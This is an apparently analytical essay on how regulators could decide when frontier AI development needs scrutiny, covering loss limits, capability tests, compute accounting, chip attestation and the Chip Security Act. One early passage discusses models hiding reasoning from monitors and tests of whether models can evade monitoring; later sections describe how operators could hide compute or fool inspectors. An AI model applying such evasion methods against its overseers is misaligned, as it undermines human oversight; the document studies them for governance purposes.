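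Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, which is part of OpenAI's reason for wanting the limit. The lower a model's loss, the more tasks it can do without writing down its reasoning, and the less a monitor can learn from reading that reasoning. Kaplan accepts this, and acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control the content of its written reasoning better than earlier models could. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his answer that developers can strengthen the separate monitoring models in step with the models they watch. The choice between the two risks depends on whether this forecast is right.

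Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's point that developers waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. When the limit rose, they might then jump well past the old value in a single run.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep training loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. The broadest is a single score built from many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Kaplan would also test whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans still are in it. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models.

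Under the plan, a developer that had trained a new frontier model would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Infobae. Finishing the model would be the trigger, and evaluators would run their tests during the wait.

These measures are harder to manipulate, but like other benchmarks they saturate and test only for skills that somebody thought of, which is why Pachocki preferred loss. Scores also depend on who runs the test. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. A limit based on such an index would need testing rules as detailed as the European Commission's rules for counting FLOP.

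### A classified test of cyber capability

The United States has a capability trigger, but participation is voluntary. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs security agencies to build a benchmark of cyber capabilities and a framework for reviewing models that reach its threshold. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, developers who opt in give the government access for up to 30 days before any wider release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

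According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are designated "covered frontier models". The benchmarking process is classified. The order may not be read as authorising compulsory licences or advance clearance for models.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) that the framework is meant to apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to each new version of an existing model. He welcomed the shorter period because companies could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a release.

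A capability test of this kind targets the danger directly. It would cover a small model that can break into computer networks but not a huge one that cannot, regardless of how many operations it took to train either. It also captures the effects of reinforcement learning, which a measure of pretraining leaves out.

The secrecy of the test has drawn most of the criticism. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that the test is secret because adversaries who studied the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Hickok objects that the public cannot learn what the threshold is or how consistently the NSA applies it, and that developers whose staff lack security clearance may not know either. In late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier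 models*, still listed the definition of a frontier model as an open question.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. American export controls offer a precedent, since the government has for decades published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for hardware, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes the same approach for AI, with a public, regularly updated screen based on compute or capability, backed by classified tests.

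The reason for secrecy applies much more to the test questions than to the kind of skill that triggers review. If the government announced that it reviews models able to attack a corporate network without human help, an adversary would learn little about what the government can detect. Keeping the exact test secret also makes it harder for a developer to train its model to score just below the threshold, but the scheme is voluntary, so a developer that wanted to avoid review could decline.

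In practice, developers may find it hard to decline. De Mooy describes eight weeks in which the government applied pressure without published criteria, time limits or a clear legal basis, and companies probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. During that time, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. De Mooy proposes a maximum length for reviews, after which the model could go on sale unless the government invoked a specific legal power. De Mooy would also require written reasons that a developer could appeal.

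Testing one model at a time also misses some capabilities. De Mooy points out that important abilities increasingly come from several models working together. Each model could score below the threshold while the group exceeded it, and the framework as described so far would not catch that.

### Rules for large developers

A size test covers a company because of its revenue or its spending on AI research, whatever any single training run costs. Regulators do not have to decide whether synthetic data or a parent model counts towards a compute total, because the parent, the small model distilled from it and any unreleased version all belong to the same company. The test suits duties that apply to a whole organisation, such as protecting models from theft or reporting how staff use them internally.

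The case for triggering on developer size grows stronger if the frontier stops depending on a few enormous runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. A rule based on size alone would cover such a company, but New York's law would not, however much the company earned, because the law requires both a run above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million.

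Accounts are also easier to check than training runs. Companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors, and these contain no algorithms or model parameters. A leading developer would have little reason to try to stay under a revenue threshold. Infobae cites a report that OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, or $500 million in less than four days. Smaller companies would have more reason to stay below the threshold or split their business between affiliates, so the rule would need to count affiliates' combined revenue.

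A revenue threshold, though, could miss a company that trains a dangerous model before it has any customers, or a government laboratory that might never have revenue. At the 2024 estimate of $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, the 90-day run on 10,000 chips would cost about $22 million. A start-up with $300 million from investors and no sales could pay for that run more than a dozen times.

A test of research spending, a broader version of the compute-spending test in New York's original bill, would cover both. But somebody must decide which engineers, chips and experiments count as AI research in a company that also runs a search engine or a cloud business. No size test will cover a small group that downloads a capable model and trains it further for harmful purposes. A capability test could, but only if the group submitted its model or somebody else found it.

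Anthropic wants a trigger based on both developer size and compute. Since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers, a tenth of the figure it supported for California's law, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Limiting the lower threshold to large developers would spare small companies the added paperwork. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

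The workload database that Dean and Larsen propose would let a regulator examine all of a company's compute use, not just individual runs. In their illustration, a company working without restraint uses 66% of its compute for research to make models more capable, compared with 20% for a company under an agreed slowdown. A regulator could set a limit on that share and look more closely at any company that exceeded it, even if no single run stood out.

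### When each signal arrives

Suppose the company with 10,000 chips finishes its 90-day run, spends two more months on reinforcement learning and then prepares a release. A size test would cover the company before the first day of training, even if it had planned no run. The EU's compute rule would require it to give notice around the start of training.

A loss limit can take effect only once there is a partly trained model to measure. Since loss falls smoothly as compute increases, the company could forecast from smaller runs roughly when it would reach the limit, and could measure the loss every few days during the run. A new training method might make that forecast wrong, and new methods are what Pachocki most wants the limit to catch. If the company reached the limit in the last week of the run, it would already have paid for nearly all the compute and would be under heavy pressure to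 finish.

Capability tests come later still. Evaluators can test a partly trained model, but its score may rise a lot during the two months of reinforcement learning. Under Executive Order 14409, the government would see the finished model at most 30 days before other organisations did. By then the company's staff could have been using it for weeks, perhaps to design its successor. Amodei's waiting period would start earlier, when training ended, and would specifically delay this internal use.

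Developer size is the earliest of these signals but also the least specific. Once a company meets the size test, it stays covered year after year, whatever computing jobs it runs. Size alone gives an inspector good reason to check a developer regularly, but no reason to choose one week or one data centre over another.

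## The case for investigating compute use that does not match declarations

Compute thresholds, loss limits and capability tests all apply to models that a regulator already knows about. A company that trains a model in secret files no notice and submits nothing for testing, but its chips still draw power, exchange data and are unavailable for other work. If an inspecting body knows how much work a company's chips did last month, and the company can account for only part of it, the inspecting body has reason to ask about the rest. This unexplained part is a compute anomaly, and it can prompt an inquiry without a whistleblower or an accusation from a foreign government.

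Lifland argues that nearly every other limit on AI development depends on this check. Suppose companies agree to wait some months before they use a new model for AI research. A company could break the promise on chips that auditors don't watch, so auditors need an account of all its compute to verify the wait. They need the same account to enforce a rule that companies get approval before a training run. Dean and Larsen extend the point to required safeguards, which a company could leave out on compute that it hides.

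Regulators can still compare declared and actual chip-hours when algorithms improve, whereas a fixed FLOP threshold goes out of date. But the amount of unexplained compute that a regulator can tolerate shrinks, because each year a hidden run needs fewer chip-hours to produce the same model. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier for this reason, and because chips are becoming faster and more plentiful. They doubt that any agreement could hold back a given level of capability indefinitely.

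### Declare, observe, subtract

The operator first declares the type, number and location of its chips, and then everything the chips did. The number of chips times the hours in the reporting period gives the total chip-hours available. Over 14 days, 100,000 chips have 33.6 million chip-hours available. Suppose the operator's records account for 29.2 million chip-hours of training, research and customer service, and it reports another 2.4 million as idle. The remaining 2 million chip-hours are unexplained.

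The inspecting body then measures the same quantities by means that the company does not control. Inspectors count the chips and use power meters to measure how long they were busy. If the count is right and the meters confirm the idle time, chips were doing unexplained work for 2.0 million chip-hours, or 6% of the total.

A company could hide unexplained compute use by overstating the compute that a real job used or by inventing a job. Inspectors therefore also have to check a sample of the declared work, usually by rerunning part of it and comparing the results. Baker and colleagues say that recognising code and data designed to fool such a rerun is an open problem.

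Any remaining discrepancy is investigated, starting with a request for clarification. The operator may refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal can support a presumption of violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

### What inspectors can observe

The number of chips matters most, because work done on uncounted chips would not show up as unexplained compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. They could start immediately, if governments let them in. Sales records provide a separate total. NVIDIA's chips make up more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's make up most of the rest, according to Bug.hr's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja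 udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. Those estimates come from revenue figures, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. They can show roughly how much compute exists, but regulators would need the makers' own delivery records to find a few thousand missing chips.

Power meters show how hard the chips are working. With a good model of the hardware, an inspector can estimate from a site's electricity use how many operations it performed, although Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to develop such models. Power draw is less useful for identifying the kind of work. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is hard to tell training from other activity by power draw if a state is trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then record the power readings of known workloads for comparison.

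Network traffic reveals more than power use about what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer's question on its own. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, lets inspectors check whether the traffic fits the declared workload, but it also captures much more of the company's business than a power meter does. Physical limits on the connections could avoid this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside, which can carry text but not the traffic of a large training run. Inspectors could then confirm that the chips serve customers by checking the cables, without reading any data or code.

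Cloud companies hold billing data on the customers who rent their chips, and may also observe other details of their use. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist start from realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can observe and derive a possible way to detect customers who split or modify their workloads to avoid a rule. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations. A cloud company should notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an international inspector would, so if it reported nothing, investigators could reasonably suspect that it was complicit.

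Both operators and developers need to make declarations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute that a developer uses from the compute that it owns, because some developers rent most of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A regulator who collected declarations from those five alone could not subtract declared use from capacity for most of the world's AI chips.

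Many operators already collect useful readings for their own use. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes a tool that reports each chip's location, power behaviour and utilisation, and the performance of the links between chips. Installing the tool is optional and operators run it themselves, so its readings would help an honest company write an accurate declaration but would not be an independent check on a dishonest one.

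Satellite images contribute least, and Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to stronger methods.

### Known data centres and hidden ones

Power meters and network taps work only where someone has installed them, so Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem. A hidden site adds nothing to either the declared or the observed total, so it creates no gap between them, however much computing goes on there.

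The same arithmetic can still help if inspectors apply it to chips instead of chip-hours. Suppose makers' records show that companies in one country bought a million chips, and inspectors can find 970,000. Some of the other 30,000 will be broken or in warehouses. But if all 30,000 were running in a hidden data centre, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, they would complete 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ninety days, more than nine times the EU's threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips, which come from few makers, over searching for secret buildings. Tracking works only if nobody can smuggle chips out of the supply chain before they are recorded.

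Baker and colleagues want to combine six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle support a complete check of both known and hidden sites.

| Layer | How it could expose undeclared use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep logs of their own activity | Current versions are probably open to hacking, and a rival state may not trust the maker |
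| Network taps | Traffic does not fit any declared workload | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings exceed what the declared work would need | Needs secure computers on which to re-run declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
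| Interviews with staff | Accounts contradict each other or the records | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies intercept messages or recruit sources | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The taps and sensors work best at a known data centre, where inspectors can attach them to the machines. Detecting hidden sites also requires inspections to confirm that chips have stayed where the owner declared them, and help from employees or intelligence agencies.

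A violator will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest check. A violator could also split a forbidden workload, for instance by running half on undeclared chips and half in the gaps of a declared data centre. To counter this, Baker and colleagues would set the limit for each check at half of the total that the agreement is meant to catch. If that total were 10²⁵ FLOP, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of unexplained compute at known sites would be enough to start an inquiry.

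### Disclosures every two weeks

The scheme that Dean and Larsen published in November 2026 applies this method to individual companies. Each company would keep a database of its workloads, convert its different chips into a common unit such as H100 equivalents, sort the workloads by purpose and estimate how much of its compute was idle. It would then publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company working without restraint, 19% of compute serves customers, 7% is idle, and most of the rest goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable.

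Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure include the conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. A regulator could use this list as a trigger. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. This sample would catch large deceptions more reliably than small ones. It would miss a mislabelled project about 4% of the time if the project used a tenth of the compute outside capabilities research, and about 74% of the time if it used a hundredth.

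A company could account for every chip-hour and still mislead the regulator about what the work was for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will cleanly separate capabilities activities from other work. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research, and they disregard activities that use little compute. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had proposed a partial solution. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the compute it counted as safety research, so any capabilities research it did there would also help its competitors.

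Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme would not withstand companies determined to cheat. They worry most about compute kept out of the company's records and capabilities research labeled as something else. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. That is still large compared with the limits they have in mind, which include a 15% cap on capabilities research. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%.

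They also want companies to publish the figures where a false statement would have consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated law. A chief executive who could be liable for the numbers would have a reason to check them internally.

Anthropic has published something close to a first declaration of compute use. In September 2026 its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants the public to have and plans to let outside evaluators monitor. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work received 6% of the compute for AI research and development during the week of 13 to 20 July, and 12% of the portion directed by AI agents.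 Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same figures as shares of the company's computing resources, which would be a much larger amount. A declaration has to state what its percentages are percentages of, along with the number of chip-hours and the idle time. Without the last two, nobody outside the company can calculate how much compute is unexplained.

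Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check on how it uses compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion, or 27%, went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about 66%, for training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had declared that it used half its compute for customers, an auditor would have had good reason to ask about the difference. Spending is only a loose guide to chip-hours, since prices differ between chips and contracts. But Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that customer demand exceeds its available compute, which would make a large idle share hard to explain to an inspector.

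### Recording everything and checking a sample

Rival states cannot rely on an auditor whom one of them appointed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for the United States and China in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Network taps in the data centre would record the traffic passing through the cables and compute a hash, a short string of characters, for each piece. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash alone. Only the hashes would leave the building, and the operator would keep the data.

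Later, the other state picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers on the site. These computers confirm that the data still produces the same hash, so the operator cannot replace it afterwards. They then repeat the computation to see whether the declared workload explains the traffic, and report the result in a form both sides agreed beforehand, such as a pass or a fail. Each state supplies its own processors for the security-critical steps and compares its results with the other's. Inspectors from both sides only have to examine simple optical parts that contain no software, such as splitters and one-way links.

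Random checks can be sparse because a secret run leaves many records. Suppose a forbidden workload produces 5,000 records and the verifier tests one record in a thousand. If testing any one of those 5,000 would expose the workload, the chance of missing them all is about 0.7%. Cankaya argues that a state which wants to cheat in secret must succeed every time, because inspectors need to catch it only once. The operator keeps the data, so the verifier can also re-examine old records with better analysis software.

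Cankaya expects a system of this kind to win political and commercial acceptance only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. That limit rules out a full mathematical proof of every computation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. Each proof needs about 72 times as much chip time as the reply, or about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving one reply in a thousand would add roughly 7% to chip time, and one in ten thousand less than 1%. The prototype covers only inference, and its developers tested it on one model.

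Cankaya thinks that company-wide totals, such as the split between training and inference, reveal too little to enforce detailed rules against a determined state. This is a stronger objection to using Dean and Larsen's disclosures in a treaty than under domestic law, where employees can testify and executives can be taken to court. The hash design also has a large gap, because it assumes that inspectors already know where the data centres are.

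### Where to set the alarm

Six per cent sounds like a small error. For the company with 100,000 chips, it is the work of 6,000 chips running day and night. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that speed, the unexplained 2.0 million chip-hours amount to:

2,016,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Every two weeks, that is about as much compute as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. After about seven weeks, the total would reach 10²⁵ FLOP. An alarm that checked each two-week period separately and went off only above 6% would never go off.

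The same percentage means very different things for companies of different sizes:

| Chips | 6% of a fortnight's compute | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Largest share that rules out 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 16 months | 13 years | 32% |
| 100,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 weeks | 16 months | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 days | 7 weeks | 0.3% |

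A regulator should therefore set the trigger as an amount of unexplained compute, based on the smallest hidden run it wants to catch. An auditor with a 6% error could be fairly sure that the company with 100,000 chips had not hidden a run of 10²⁶ FLOP this year, but could not rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Adding up the differences between declared and measured compute over a longer period helps to catch small, steady diversions. Suppose that honest errors are typically 3% in either direction each fortnight, and that a company diverts 2% of its compute. No single fortnight would look odd. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the average over 26 fortnights falls to 3% ÷ √26, or about 0.6%. A steady 2% would then stand out, but by that time the company would have diverted about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that always points the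 same way, such as when a meter reads 2% too low. A regulator would need one alarm for a large gap in a single fortnight and another for a smaller gap that persists for months.

These totals are upper limits. Training one model takes many linked chips working at the same time, so 2 million chip-hours scattered across thousands of machines, a few minutes at a time, would be much less useful. A gap that falls mostly on one group of closely linked machines deserves attention sooner than a scattered gap of the same size. Scattered hours still matter because a company could use them for small experiments or to generate training data.

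How large a gap a treaty should allow between declared and observed compute use is partly a political choice. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept and did not come from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

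### What the method costs

The records needed for the subtraction are also valuable to outsiders. The database that Dean and Larsen describe points to research code and datasets and includes many transcripts of what customers asked the model. A competitor who obtained it could see which experiments the company thought worth running. Even simple monitoring data can leak. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that about 300 organisations had left an NVIDIA monitoring tool open to the internet on more than 2,000 servers, so outsiders could see what hardware they had and how heavily they were using it. The tool also had a flaw that let attackers crash it remotely, which would have left the operators without readings.

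Hashes and sealed computers reduce this exposure but do not remove it. Revealing less also leaves more uncertainty, and War on the Rocks argues that domestic opponents of an agreement can cite that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

Others object to the surveillance itself. Plan A, a proposal for an American–Chinese agreement from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the disclosure scheme, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and critics called it a global panopticon. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, and guesses that the rules might raise chip prices by a few per cent. The comparison works well for registering and counting chips. It works less well for the plan's requirement that data centres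 that train AI be able to prove they are running the code they claim to run, because a pharmacy does not have to show what its customers do after taking their pills. Baker and colleagues would apply the rules only to organisations with thousands of high-end chips, so that ordinary users are not affected.

Much of the verification equipment is also not ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. The amount is much easier to verify than the allocation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that most of the methods it surveyed needed years of research. One of the more promising methods, a secure processor that could be added to existing chips, might take just under two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined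 state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress, although programmes that rely on staff could start sooner.

Work on verifying AI workloads was still unfinished in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. A treaty to pause training signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Better tools for checking workloads would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted uses.

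## The case for treating a missed report as a signal

A missed report is easier to detect than unexplained compute. An inspecting body needs only a list of the reports it expects and their due dates, whereas finding unexplained compute takes meters, records and some way to test whether the records are true. A clerk can notice that a company's filing has not come, and a server can detect that one chip out of 100,000 has stopped replying, without access to any code or training data.

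A missed report also puts the burden of explanation on the developer. Inspectors who suspect hidden compute must first show that the gap is larger than their own measurement error, but a missed report is indisputable, and the developer holds the repair tickets and network logs that would explain it. Similarly, in the nuclear template, inspectors can ask for more access because they lack information, without evidence of a violation.

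Supporters can add that no reporting scheme works without such a rule. If nobody investigates missing reports, a company can hide a training run by stopping its reports.

However, a missed report can be noticed only if somebody expects it, so this signal does not catch smuggled chips that were never registered. It also does not catch companies that file false reports on time.

### How a chip proves what it is

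Attestation starts at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

Later, a server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that the server has never used before. The chip hashes its settings and its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), adds the challenge, and signs the whole message with its private key. The server checks the signature and traces the certificate back to the manufacturer. It also checks that the hashes match those of an unaltered chip and that the message contains the new challenge, so that no one can replay an old reply.

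A reply that fails these checks is evidence that someone has changed the chip or is impersonating it. If no reply comes, someone may have tampered with the chip, but it may also have broken down or lost its network connection.

NVIDIA already runs a service of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA, a small program on the operator's machine collects the signed measurements and sends them to the company's verification server, which returns a pass or fail. The checks run daily or on demand. The program can read data from the machine but cannot change its settings.

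The method depends on keeping the chip's private key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting this key the main security problem for location checks, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. Another computer could then send valid reports on the chip's behalf, and no report would be missed.

### Identity, location and workload

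Identity reports, which establish which chip is replying, are the most mature. Fleet Intelligence provides them for NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It monitors the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, but doesn't provide identity reports for them, even though they have the necessary hardware. A talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) traced NVIDIA's attestation system back to Hopper and to confidential computing, a technique that protects data from the owner of the machine processing it.

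Location reports exist in rough form. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* describes how NVIDIA's tool combines these delays with attestation data to estimate which country a chip is in. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of such timing at about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and the timing doesn't show who is renting the chip.

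Workload reporting is still mostly at the proposal stage. The nearest existing tool is confidential computing. Intel offers a service that checks evidence from a protected virtual machine and passes the graphics chip's evidence to NVIDIA. This lets a customer learn which software the machine started with, but not whether it later trained a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor beside the chip that would save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared workload. An enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

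For now, then, a missing attestation report can raise a question about a chip, but it gives no direct information about a training run.

### Chips that stop without renewal

Under a proposed design called offline licensing, a chip's firmware would let it run at full speed only while it held a licence, a small signed file that names the chip and grants it a fixed amount of computing. Once the chip had used up the grant, it would slow down or stop until the owner loaded a new licence. The owner could do this by hand, so the chip would need no internet connection. A regulator who issued the licences could refuse to renew them for an owner who had stopped reporting.

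Under ordinary attestation, chips keep computing while the inspecting body asks why a report is missing. If chips instead need a licence to run, they stop when it lapses, which gives the owner a strong reason to get in touch. Mistakes are also more disruptive, because chips in a large training run work in step and one that stops can hold up thousands of others. Licences would therefore have to last longer than ordinary interruptions. If a chip renewed a 14-day licence every day, it would have to miss 14 renewals in a row before it stopped.

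The political objection is harder to answer. Whoever controls the signing key could shut down another country's data centres during a dispute, and anyone who stole the key could license any chip. Few governments would accept that dependence on a rival.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported chips through the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling AI chips to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

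Huizenga (2026) offered a version to the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism could time a chip's replies to a trusted server, but the department could also accept periodic audits at the customer's site, or periodic attestations by a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for. The amendment would not direct the department to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, so renewable licences are unlikely under this law.

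One clause comes close to a missed-report trigger. It would create a duty to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, even if nobody knows where the chip went. The clause allows reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, and it also covers evidence of tampering.

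Lawmakers seem to have weakened this clause. Under the March committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the final rule "includes" the duty, while under Huizenga's June text it "may include" the duty. Eastland reports that the last negotiations changed little, but Congress had not released the final bill, so the clause's wording was still unknown.

Rehman also objects that the Act calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. An earlier draft set a 180-day deadline for the mechanisms, half the time the later versions allow.

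The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that running the scheme would take the equivalent of ten more full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Breaking the rules would count as an export control violation, with civil penalties of up to about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, according to Mondaq.

The Act covers training runs only narrowly because the June text exempts chips inside the United States. A developer that trained its models in Texas would owe no reports.

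In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the scheme's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, remembers NVIDIA's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing.

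On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that covers more than 100,000 chips. A missing report had no significance while operators could decline to install the tool. It could now be a signal, but Voltgrid News found no start date in the announcement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties or enforcement procedures.

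### Late filings

Companies also miss reporting deadlines. Under California's SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and give the state in writing. Developers usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

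If a large developer misses either kind of report, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At its reported revenue, OpenAI takes in that much in less than eleven minutes. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to. A late summary gives the state no right to examine the model or visit the company.

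Under European law, if a developer fails to notify the European Commission that its model has crossed the compute threshold, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the developer for an intentional or negligent breach. It can also request information and separately fine a developer that doesn't answer. If the information it gathers is insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. A developer that notifies late therefore doesn't face an evaluation right away, but it can face one if it leaves a request for information unanswered.

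Under both laws, a regulator cannot always tell when a report is missing, and no penalty would fix that. California's quarterly summary has a due date, so an official can see when it is late. But an incident report is due only if an incident happens, and a notice to the Commission is due only if a training run crosses the threshold. If a company hides the incident or the run, the regulator receives nothing, just as it would from a company with nothing to report.

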